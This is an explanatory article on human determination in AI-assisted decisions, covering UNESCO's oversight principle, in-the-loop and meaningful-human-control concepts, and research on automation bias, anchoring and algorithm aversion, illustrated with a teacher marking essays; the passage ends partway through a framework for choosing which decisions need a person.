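# Human determination in AI-assisted decisions: how a person makes and owns the decision

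## What it means for a person to make and own a decision

Human determination is the principle that a person makes the decision and answers for it, whatever an AI tool suggests. It concerns judgements about individuals, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy, whether a defendant gets bail, whether a claimant keeps a benefit, or what mark a student receives. Software may supply a score, flag, ranking or draft before anyone decides, and the principle governs what is left for the person to do. The name comes from "human oversight and determination", a principle in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021. Two related ideas are keeping a "human in the loop" of an automated process, which comes from engineering, and "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons.

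### An essay and a suggested mark

A teacher is marking history essays. Before she opens the first one, the school's AI tool suggests a mark of 58 out of 100. The next grade starts at 60, so two more marks would raise the student's grade. The teacher is the decision-maker, the named person who judges the case and has the power to settle it. The student is the affected person. The 58 is a suggestion, which here means any output of an AI tool that bears on the decision.

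Suppose that 58 is also the mark that ends up in the school's records. It can get there in several ways.

The tool may have informed the decision. The teacher reads the essay against the marking criteria and notices that the tool scored the use of evidence lower than she would. She rereads the two relevant paragraphs and concludes that the lower score is right. She enters 58 and can explain the mark.

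The tool may effectively have made the decision. It is late, and the teacher has thirty essays to mark. The teacher skims the first page, thinks the suggested 58 looks about right and clicks to accept. If the screen had shown 52 or 65, that would have looked about right too.

Or the tool may have made the decision outright. The software writes 58 to the student's record overnight and nobody opens the essay.

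A record that shows only the mark is consistent with all of these histories. Agreement with the tool proves little either way, since a careful reader will often agree with a good tool. Whether the tool informed the decision or effectively made it depends on what mark the teacher would have entered if the same essay had come with a different number. The line is not sharp, because a suggestion that informs her should move her a little, as a colleague's second opinion would. But if she would have followed the tool's number whatever it was, her reading had no effect on the mark. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion, or on the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence, makes this more likely.

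### Making a decision and owning it

A person makes a decision when they weigh the case and could settle it differently, and owns it when they give the reasons for it and bear the consequences. People usually do both together, so ordinary speech has one word for them, but a person can do either without the other.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses the case of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She chose the method knowing it was random, and other people will hold her to account for the result, so she owns the outcome even though she never weighed its merits. A teacher is in much the same position if she accepts thirty suggested marks without reading them and later tells a parent that the marks are hers and she stands by them.

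Her ownership is incomplete, though. She can bear the consequences by correcting the mark or facing a complaint, but she cannot honestly give the parent her reasons for the 58, because she had none. Any explanation she offers will be one she composed afterwards. So the two halves of the principle are less independent than they first appear, because a person who never considered a case can accept blame for it but cannot report her reasoning.

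In another version of the case, an outside examiner reads the essay carefully, disagrees with the tool and raises the mark to 63. Her name appears nowhere, the exam board's letter gives no reasons, and the school tells the student that the result is final. The examiner used real judgement to make the decision, but nobody owns it, and the student has no one to ask about it.

A person can also fall short of making a decision by lacking the power to settle the case or by not weighing it. A teacher may weigh an essay thoroughly and arrive at 65, only to find that the software rejects the mark because it is more than three points from the suggestion. Her colleague can change any mark with one click but never opens an essay.

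### The UNESCO principle

UNESCO's General Conference asked for a standard-setting text on AI ethics in November 2019. In March 2020 its Director-General appointed a drafting group of 24 independent experts from all the agency's regions (UNESCO, 2021). The group completed the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2020) in May. Consultations that summer drew more than 50,000 comments, and the group finished the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2020) in September. Government representatives negotiated the text in 2021. States apply the adopted version voluntarily.

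In paragraph 35, under the heading "Human oversight and determination", UNESCO asks member states to ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed, at any stage of an AI system's life cycle, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". A school or a company is a legal entity, so naming an institution is enough to meet this requirement. The same paragraph allows for public as well as individual oversight. Under paragraph 68, states should not give AI systems legal personality, so an AI system should not itself become one of the legal entities held responsible.

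Under paragraph 36, people may sometimes choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy", but the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains theirs, and "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The paragraph ends: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions. Efficacy ordinarily means achieving the intended result, which is different from efficiency, so a school that wanted only to save marking hours would have to stretch the word's meaning to use it as a justification.

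The principle became stricter from draft to draft. In May 2020 the experts wrote that humans "would have to share control" with AI systems. In the September draft humans "would have to rely" on them, and in the adopted text they "would choose to rely" on them. The final wording makes reliance a choice rather than a necessity, so people can ask for the reasons behind it. Neither draft of this paragraph had the sentence on life and death.

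The most important use of the word "determination" is in paragraph 26, on proportionality, where UNESCO calls for "final human determination" in certain scenarios. The September draft limited these to life-and-death decisions, and the adopted text adds decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse".

In these passages, people or their institutions must always own a decision, in the sense of being responsible for it, but they don't always have to make it. People may cede control in limited contexts, and a person must have the final word only where the stakes are high or the result is hard to undo. UNESCO is stricter about diagnosis and treatment, where it wants humans always to take the final decision (paragraph 123). For education it asks only for "strict requirements" on systems that monitor learners, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour (paragraph 104). The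 teacher can correct a 58 on a term essay next week, but a 58 in a final examination that loses the student a university place is closer to the high-stakes or hard-to-undo decisions in paragraph 26.

The teacher cannot tell from any of this how much reading, thinking or freedom to depart from the suggestion amounts to determination. The law was no more exact when Huq (2020) surveyed it in *A Right to a Human Decision*. European law had adopted such a right and American law was moving the same way, but no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

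### In, on and out of the loop

A common way to be more exact is to describe where the person stands in the process. A person is *in the loop* when nothing takes effect until she acts. She is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while she watches and can step in. People are *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody watches the individual case. In the essay example, the teacher is in the loop if the 58 waits on her screen for approval, on the loop if it goes to the student at six o'clock unless she stops it, and out of the loop if it goes to the student without anyone checking it.

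*Teacher in the Loop* (2022), a training sheet from the French computing research institute Inria, presents three levels of teacher oversight for AI, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed in 2020. An application that evaluates high-stakes exams or diagnoses a learning disability needs a teacher "in the loop". It should recommend a decision and give an educator enough transparent information to review it, and the educator then decides whether to carry it out. An adaptive platform that picks the next exercise needs only a teacher "over the loop", the centre's term for "on the loop". An educational app for use outside school can run without a teacher's oversight if harm is unlikely and would be minor.

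The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful mainly for showing what happens when the teacher does nothing. The essay goes unmarked if she is in the loop, but the student gets a 58 if she is on it. But the terms describe a position in a workflow, and a person can occupy that position without making the decision. The teacher who clicked "accept" on a skimmed essay was in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about weapons, where an operator in the loop may do nothing more than press a button by reflex when a light goes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that being on the loop has a further weakness, because the system may work at a pace and scale far beyond what any supervisor can follow.

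When an algorithm does something badly, lawmakers often try to fix the problem by adding a person to the process. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

The debate over autonomous weapons produced a more demanding test, meaningful human control. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the concept developed around the idea that people must keep both control of autonomous systems and moral responsibility for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven objected that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant.

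Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is morally responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is also the person's own. An agoraphobic man who sees good reason to go out and help a stranger, but cannot bring himself to do it, is not responsive enough to reasons. Someone who acts on indoctrination may respond to reasons well, but the reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and restate the two requirements as conditions on the people and machine together. They call these conditions tracking and tracing, and hold that meaningful human control needs both.

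An arrangement satisfies *tracking* when it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. "Responds" has a strict sense here, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The result must be correct, and it must be one that would have been different if the relevant facts had been different. An image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by detecting the snow behind the wolves fails the second condition, because it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

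For the essay, the relevant reasons are the marking criteria, such as the quality of the argument and the use of evidence. Tracking then comes down to conditionals like these:

- If the argument were weaker, and the length, vocabulary and layout stayed the same, the mark would be lower.
- If the argument were just as strong but took an unfamiliar form, the mark would not fall.

A tool that responds mainly to length and vocabulary fails both, even when 58 happens to be the right mark. The arrangement can still pass because it includes the teacher. If she reads the essay and corrects the mark if its argument merits a different one, she supplies the responsiveness that the tool lacks. If she accepts the mark on the screen, the arrangement is only as responsive as the tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfection, and they accept that people must set a threshold for sufficient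 reliability.

Deciding whose reasons count is a further, normative choice. In their view, a self-driving car should follow the public rules of traffic and need not follow a driver's private interpretation of them. Likewise, the mark should follow the course criteria, not the teacher's dislike of long sentences. The teacher's own reasons may also conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which are close in time to the action and narrow in content, and more distant, or distal, ones. A system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and fail to track the distal ones. At eleven at night, the teacher's proximal reason is to finish this pile, and an "accept all" button serves it very well. The same button may do nothing for her distal reason, which is that marks should show students how good their work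 is.

*Tracing* requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to meet two conditions. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they are answerable but overestimate the weapon. In the school example, the company that sells the marking tool knows that it is unreliable on short essays but assumes that teachers check its marks, while the teacher knows that she is answerable for the mark but believes the tool is better than it is. Neither meets both conditions, and the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

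Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier time. A pilot can normally override an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, and is supposed to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but did not, and later finds that he cannot override the system, he may be responsible for the collision even though he could do nothing when it happened. If he checked properly and the fault lay in design or maintenance, responsibility moves to the people who caused the fault. Similarly, a teacher who discovers in June that the software will not accept her corrections may be responsible if she could have found out in September, but if the vendor concealed the problem, responsibility moves to the vendor. On this view, one purpose of tracing is to ensure that someone is able and motivated to act before anything goes wrong.

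*Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to computerised decision support, extends both conditions from weapons to tools that make suggestions while a doctor acts. The teacher's situation is similar.

Meeting both conditions is not enough for human determination. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, and they leave open that a highly autonomous weapon might one day be under meaningful human control with no operator deciding on each attack. Other writers on weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the moment it happens. An exam board could set the criteria, test its marking software thoroughly, appoint an official who understands it and answers for it, and release every mark without anyone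 reviewing it. That might satisfy tracking and tracing, but no person would have decided the mark for any particular student's essay. Control also doesn't guarantee a good decision. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and fully culpable.

### Three reasons for the principle

Whether the exam board's arrangement is good enough depends on why anyone wants a person to decide. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) lists a mixture of purposes for human monitors: human agency and accountability, legal safeguards and quality control. Three reasons underlie these purposes, and one can hold when another does not.

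The most familiar reason to involve a person is to catch errors, since someone who checks a tool's output may notice its mistakes. Ideally, that person steps in when the algorithm is wrong or discriminatory and leaves it alone when it is right. The strength of this reason depends on whether human checking improves decisions in practice. Oxford Law Blogs reported a finding that putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decision-making but decreased its accuracy. On that evidence, anyone who cared only about errors would want to change the person's role or drop it.

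Individual justice is the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A predictive model gives the same output for any two people whose recorded features match, however else they differ. Suppose the student wrote her essay as a dialogue between two historians, a form that no marking scheme covers. The marker would have to judge from the essay itself whether this was an evasion or an achievement. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

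How far the claim holds depends on how strictly individual justice is defined. If it means taking in more of the facts, a capable language model given the essay and a note on the student's circumstances could go some way towards it. If it means judging without generalising from earlier cases, a system that learned from earlier cases cannot do it, and a teacher who has read a thousand essays may not fully manage it either. Binns himself acknowledges that individual justice has to fit alongside consistency and non-discrimination, and that people may apply their judgement unevenly. For example, if the teacher looks closely only at the essays of students whose parents complain, the other students get only the tool's assessment. In an earlier talk, *Human judgements in AI loops*, Binns (2020) also doubted the division of labour in which algorithms find the patterns and people handle the exceptions,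 and suggested that it may raise more ethical questions than it resolves.

The remaining reason is answerability. In *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, Binns (2018) argues that accountable decision-makers must justify the outputs of their automated systems to the people they decide about. Drawing on the democratic ideal of public reason, he holds that these justifications should rest on grounds that people with different values could all accept. The student can examine and dispute a reason such as "Your second section asserts that the treaty caused the war and offers no evidence", but "The model predicted 58" gives her nothing to dispute. Under UNESCO's paragraph 38, people should be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

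Better tools weaken some of these reasons more than others. If the software marks more accurately than the teacher, the argument from errors weakens and may reverse. The argument from answerability does not change, because somebody still owes the student an explanation even when the mark is accurate. Individual justice, on Binns's account, does not depend on accuracy either.

The reasons also support different uses of a teacher's time. Suppose a school's tool marks every essay, and its teachers have time to reread one in five. To catch errors, the school should give them the essays on which the tool is least reliable and those close to a grade boundary, including our 58. For individual justice, it should look for essays that are unusual or whose writers are. These are hard to find without reading every essay, so the school might let any student ask for a human reading. For answerability,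 it could leave most essays unread at first and keep the teachers' time for explaining marks to students who ask about them and hearing their challenges.

Hiding the student's name from the teacher removes one source of error, her expectations about who writes good essays. It also hides what individual justice may require her to know, for instance that the student is writing in her third language or that the school handed her the wrong source pack. Answerability doesn't depend on whether the teacher knows the student's name, but the student must be able to find out the teacher's.

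## Why people accept automated suggestions without checking them

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. If the marking tool suggests 58 for an essay that deserves 65 and the teacher enters 58, she has made an error of commission. If the tool also flags copied passages but misses a page taken from a textbook, and she doesn't notice it either, she has made an error of omission. This second kind of error is harder to guard against because there is no suggestion on the screen for her to question.

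### The flight-simulator experiments

Psychologists first measured both errors in aviation, where computers were taking over route planning and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass" cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both errors.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a simpler experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction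 on another six.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for students working alone. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it was silent or wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the aid's error rate, the aid would no longer improve the total once it failed on about one event in five. A manager who looked only at the totals would see the improvement but miss the errors that students hardly ever made when working alone.

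On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested whether flying with a co-pilot reduced errors compared with flying alone. The co-pilot shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to errors of omission or commission. Telling students that they must verify every instruction and adding the word "Verify" to the display did not help either. Explaining the two types of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

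### Attention shifts away from a reliable tool

A student in the simulator who followed a wrong instruction from the aid may have seen the gauge and believed the aid instead, or may never have looked at the gauge. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. The students mostly chose the source described as more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equal. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges. But students could see the gauge readings in the scenario without effort, so it is weak evidence of how people handle conflicting information when they are busy.

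Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military that people accept automated suggestions unchecked mainly because their attention is limited. When people have several things to do, they take attention away from whatever seems to be going well, which is likely to include a tool that is nearly always right. A teacher using one to mark thirty essays need not decide to trust it each time, because her attention has already moved to the next essay, the comments she has to write, or tomorrow's lesson. A wrong mark that nobody notices looks the same to her as a right one, so her experience seems to confirm that it was safe not to check.

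Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When the system failed, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the researchers could see what each person had looked at. In earlier, similar studies, between 21% and 75% of participants had followed a wrong diagnosis. Among those who opened all the necessary readings, only a minority followed it.

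Not looking was therefore the main cause, but Manzey and colleagues found evidence of two others. Some people saw the contradictory reading and discounted it. Others opened the right reading but did not take it in, which the researchers compared to looking without seeing. A teacher may likewise scroll through every page of an essay with 58 in mind and not notice that the third section answers the objection the tool flagged.

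### Anchoring on a number already seen

A teacher who reads the essay attentively may still end up too close to 58. Anchoring is the tendency for a number that someone has already seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Researchers often measure the pull as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (suggestion − initial judgement)

If the teacher would have given 66 on her own but enters 62 after seeing the suggested 58, the weight she gave the suggestion is (62 − 66) ÷ (58 − 66), or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the suggestion and 1 if she adopted it.

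In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring among 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI prediction on the screen. A statistical model of their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the prediction.

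Giving a suggestion that much weight is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who gets advice from an independent and equally good judge should move about halfway towards it, and people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice from others. The experts still moved towards the prediction when it was poor, though less far, and this is stronger evidence of bias. The 0.44 figure may also overstate the tool's influence. Two readings of the same image will tend to agree with a decent prediction because all three are close to the truth, and Rosbach and colleagues had no comparison group that repeated the task without AI.

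In ordinary marking, a teacher who sees the tool's mark of 58 before she starts reading has no initial judgement of her own to compare it with. She doesn't know that she would otherwise have given 66, so she cannot tell that the tool has influenced her mark. If she recorded her own mark before seeing the tool's, she could at least see any change she then made.

### The arithmetic of checking

Checking also costs time, and the person who spends the time is usually not the one who suffers from the mistake. A check pays the reviewer only if

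chance the tool is wrong × chance a check finds the error × loss to the reviewer > cost of the check

Suppose a teacher uses an AI tool to mark essays. The tool gets 2% of marks wrong, a five-minute check of each essay finds half of the errors, and each undetected error later leads to an hour of meetings and paperwork for her. Checking an essay then takes her five minutes and saves her 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes on average. For thirty essays, she would spend two and a half hours to save 18 minutes, so skipping the checks looks sensible to her.

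That calculation leaves out the student's loss. If a wrong mark makes the student lose a university place, we might count the harm as 100 hours of someone's time, or 6,000 minutes. The same check is then worth 60 minutes, twelve times as long as it takes. For a term essay that the teacher can correct next week, the student's loss is much smaller, and skipping the check may be reasonable for everyone. At these rates, teachers spend 500 minutes checking for each wrong mark they find.

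A more accurate tool can make the final marks worse. Suppose the tool is wrong 20% of the time and checking an essay saves the teacher six minutes on average. She checks every essay and catches half of the errors, so 10% of the final marks are wrong. If the vendor reduces the error rate to 15%, a check saves only 4.5 minutes, which no longer justifies the time it takes. The teacher stops checking, and 15% of the final marks are wrong. In practice the change would be less abrupt, because teachers stop at different points and can check only the essays that look doubtful. But a fall in the tool's error rate doesn't guarantee an equal fall in the number of wrong marks that reach students.

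A teacher who doesn't know an automated marking tool's error rate has to guess it from the errors she happens to find. If she checks less of the tool's marking, she finds fewer errors, which can make the tool seem more accurate than it is.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort in an experiment where 2,784 participants reviewed greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct the ones they flagged. Those who had to make corrections, and so had more work to do when they found an error, were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In the teacher's case, if changing a mark takes ten minutes, finding an error saves her 50 minutes instead of 60, and the average benefit of a check falls from 0.6 minutes to 0.5.

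Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for good performance, which had no consistent effect. If people were simply weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, a large enough bonus should have made them check more. Either this bonus was too small, or people often skip checking without weighing anything. Appealing to people's sense of responsibility may not make them check more either. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions over their own.

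### Authority and fluent text

Some suggestions influence people because of their source. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes experiments in which 977 people decided which research abstracts to include in a review. Some saw an AI recommendation, some an AI disapproval and some neither. The abstracts appeared with the name of a prestigious journal, a less prestigious one or no journal. The AI's appraisal strongly and consistently affected the decisions of Western graduate students, Asian bachelor's-degree holders and Western professionals. The journal's name had little effect, except that a prestigious journal's name led people to include more irrelevant abstracts.

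This result alone does not show that people deferred to authority, because a participant could reasonably treat the AI's appraisal as evidence about the abstract, since it might have picked up something she missed. A better test would vary the apparent source of the advice. In a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that they relied more on the AI, even when its advice contradicted information they already had.

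People's stated opinions of a tool are a poor guide to how much they will rely on it. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Reliance may also depend on the role an organisation gives the tool. Macnamara suggests that researchers may defer less to an AI they use as an assistant than to one they use as a judge or an independent second coder, though nobody has tested this. A school may give its marking software more authority by calling it a "second marker" than by calling it a "marking assistant".

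Language models give people another reason to accept a suggestion, because they can explain it in good prose. Suppose the suggested mark of 58 comes with this comment: "The essay presents a clear line of argument but relies on assertion where evidence is needed." The teacher can take such a comment from a colleague as a sign of careful reading, since it would be hard to write without it. But a language model can write an equally polished comment for a wrong mark, and this one is general enough to fit many other essays.

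*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make advice from language models seem more credible than older kinds of automated advice, but it doesn't test this with an experiment. The closest evidence is a medical study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though some explanations contained significant errors. The study looked at explanations in general, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from good prose and how much from being given reasons.

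### How often experts are misled

The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of the largest effects come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with AI-generated ratings to help them. Romeo and Conti report these accuracy figures:

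| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it is larger than the harm alone. But even the very experienced group got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

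Rosbach and colleagues used a narrower measure, based on a DNA test that needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. An estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test result. The researchers counted the cases in which an expert's estimate was on the right side when the expert worked alone but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong prediction. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

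That figure understates the chance that a wrong prediction will mislead an expert, because the 560 cases include those in which the prediction was right or the expert was already wrong, and nobody could have been misled in those. Experts also moved from the wrong side to the right one 29 times after seeing a correct prediction. So when experts changed sides to agree with the tool, they ended up wrong more often than right, even though their percentage estimates were closer to the truth on average with the tool than without it.

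Results like these depend on whose answers are treated as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants classified medical images and recorded a decision before and after seeing the AI's output. According to the dataset's original labels, the output turned 184 wrong decisions into right ones and 59 right decisions into wrong ones. The researchers then judged the decisions against an independent standard set by radiologists, using only the 27 unambiguous images. By that standard, the output corrected 61 decisions and introduced 40 errors. The ratio of corrections to new errors fell from about three to one to about three to two. If the official answers contain the same mistakes as the tool, people who follow those mistakes will be scored as accurate.

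*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. All four that found none had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. Lack of motivation probably explains part of the effect in those five studies. It is a less convincing explanation for Dratsch's radiologists, although people may check less in an experiment than when a patient is depending on them.

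Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They searched for studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so their review cannot show how common the bias is in ordinary work. Three of the studies found something else. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts, with an algorithm's scores as advice. Participants were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores. They followed the algorithm selectively, when it agreed with a stereotype they already held. This may be worse for the people affected than uniform automation bias, because decision-makers are least likely to question the low scores of those who most need that check.

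### Experience and time pressure

Experience usually helps people catch automated errors, but not every kind. In Dratsch's experiment, less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept ratings that were wrongly high (errors of commission), but errors of omission were similar across all three experience groups. Among 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, Kücking and colleagues found that those with diagnostic expertise or wound care training were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice. In Rosbach's study, more experienced pathologists also gave the prediction less weight. An expert can check a wrong suggestion against her own judgement, but when the tool makes no suggestion, she has no particular reason to consult that judgement.

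Seniority can make people more likely to accept automated suggestions unchecked. Mosier and colleagues found in one study that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Keding and Meissner studied 150 senior executives making research investment decisions and found that AI advice improved their decisions but also led them to overestimate its reliability because they saw it as objective. Someone with twenty years of experience at a task may have almost no experience with the tool's failures.

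Confidence has a similarly mixed effect. The pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the prediction, but those who were more confident while using the tool relied on it more. A teacher's certainty after seeing the suggested mark may come partly from the suggestion.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. The experts abandoned a right judgement for a wrong AI prediction equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 out of 280 cases. But those mistakes were bigger under time pressure, with estimates an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the prediction more weight under time pressure, 0.48 compared with 0.41. With only 19 of these mistakes in each condition, the study could easily have missed a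 difference in frequency.

Other experiments have found that time pressure can either increase or reduce reliance on automation. The effect may depend on which step people skip. If they skip the evidence, the suggestion has more influence, but if the tool takes time to use, they may skip the tool instead. Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI more when they had less time to decide after seeing its suggestion, and trusted themselves more when they had longer to look at the case beforehand. People resisted the suggestions better in spatial reasoning tasks, even when they were short of time.

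### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a tool's suggestions even when they are better than their own judgement. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall. Macnamara's reasons for the aversion include that people can explain their decisions, that they have a reputation to protect, and that others see them as able to take responsibility. These are partly reasons for wanting a person to decide in the first place, so a teacher who prefers her own judgement is not always irrational.

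Aversion can still do harm. A teacher who raises a correct mark of 58 to 65 because she dislikes the software is unfair to the other students. Doctors may be missing some of the benefit of AI for similar reasons. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Aversion is one possible explanation, but the doctors may also have asked the model the wrong questions. The pathologists in Rosbach's study were reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their own first estimate, whether or not the predictions were correct.

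Scepticism can be useful when there are errors to find. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. People sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. With a tool that was almost never wrong, the sceptics would have had fewer errors to find and more opportunities to change correct figures by mistake.

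Whether people trust an automated aid too much or too little depends partly on the errors they have noticed. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failure changes people's behaviour more than a period of reliable work does. Only a failure that someone notices can have this effect, so a teacher who rarely checks her marking tool will keep trusting it for a long time and then lose her trust suddenly, perhaps when a parent points out an absurd mark. First impressions matter too. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

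The kind of task also matters. People tend to trust machines with calculation and other mechanical work, and prefer humans for social, emotional or ethical judgements. They are less averse to automated judgements when the criteria are clear and objective, so a teacher may readily accept software's marks for a vocabulary test but resist them for an essay on the causes of a war.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. People who knew very little about AI were more inclined to avoid it, and those with extensive knowledge were the most balanced. A short introduction to AI could therefore move a sceptical teacher towards over-reliance.

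The same teacher can show both tendencies in one year. In the autumn she accepts every suggested mark. In January she finds that the tool gave 40 to an excellent essay, and for the rest of the term she ignores its marks, including the many that are right. She needs appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. To tell the difference, she has to look at the essay. Trusting the tool more or less in general will not help her do this, because it changes how she treats right and wrong suggestions alike.

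## Choosing which decisions a person must take

A teacher has time to look closely at only some cases, so a school that demands human judgement for every decision will get very little of it in each. It will do better to work out which decisions need a person and let software handle the rest.

### Four questions to ask in order

A school can ask these questions about each kind of decision, stopping as soon as an answer settles who decides:

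1. How serious is the effect, and can someone undo it before it does harm? If it is minor and easy to undo, software can decide, as long as the affected person can get a mistake corrected. Otherwise, go on.
2. Do the criteria need interpretation? If so, a person decides.
3. Could a person know something relevant that the tool cannot? If so, a person decides.
4. Does the school owe the affected person someone answerable before the decision takes effect? If so, a person decides. If not, software can decide, but a named member of staff must be able to explain the result and change it.

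Seriousness comes first because it settles the most cases. UNESCO's test for "final human determination" also depends on stakes and reversibility. The school has to count later effects too. A practice quiz is minor, but it becomes part of a more serious decision if its scores determine who moves up to a higher maths set.

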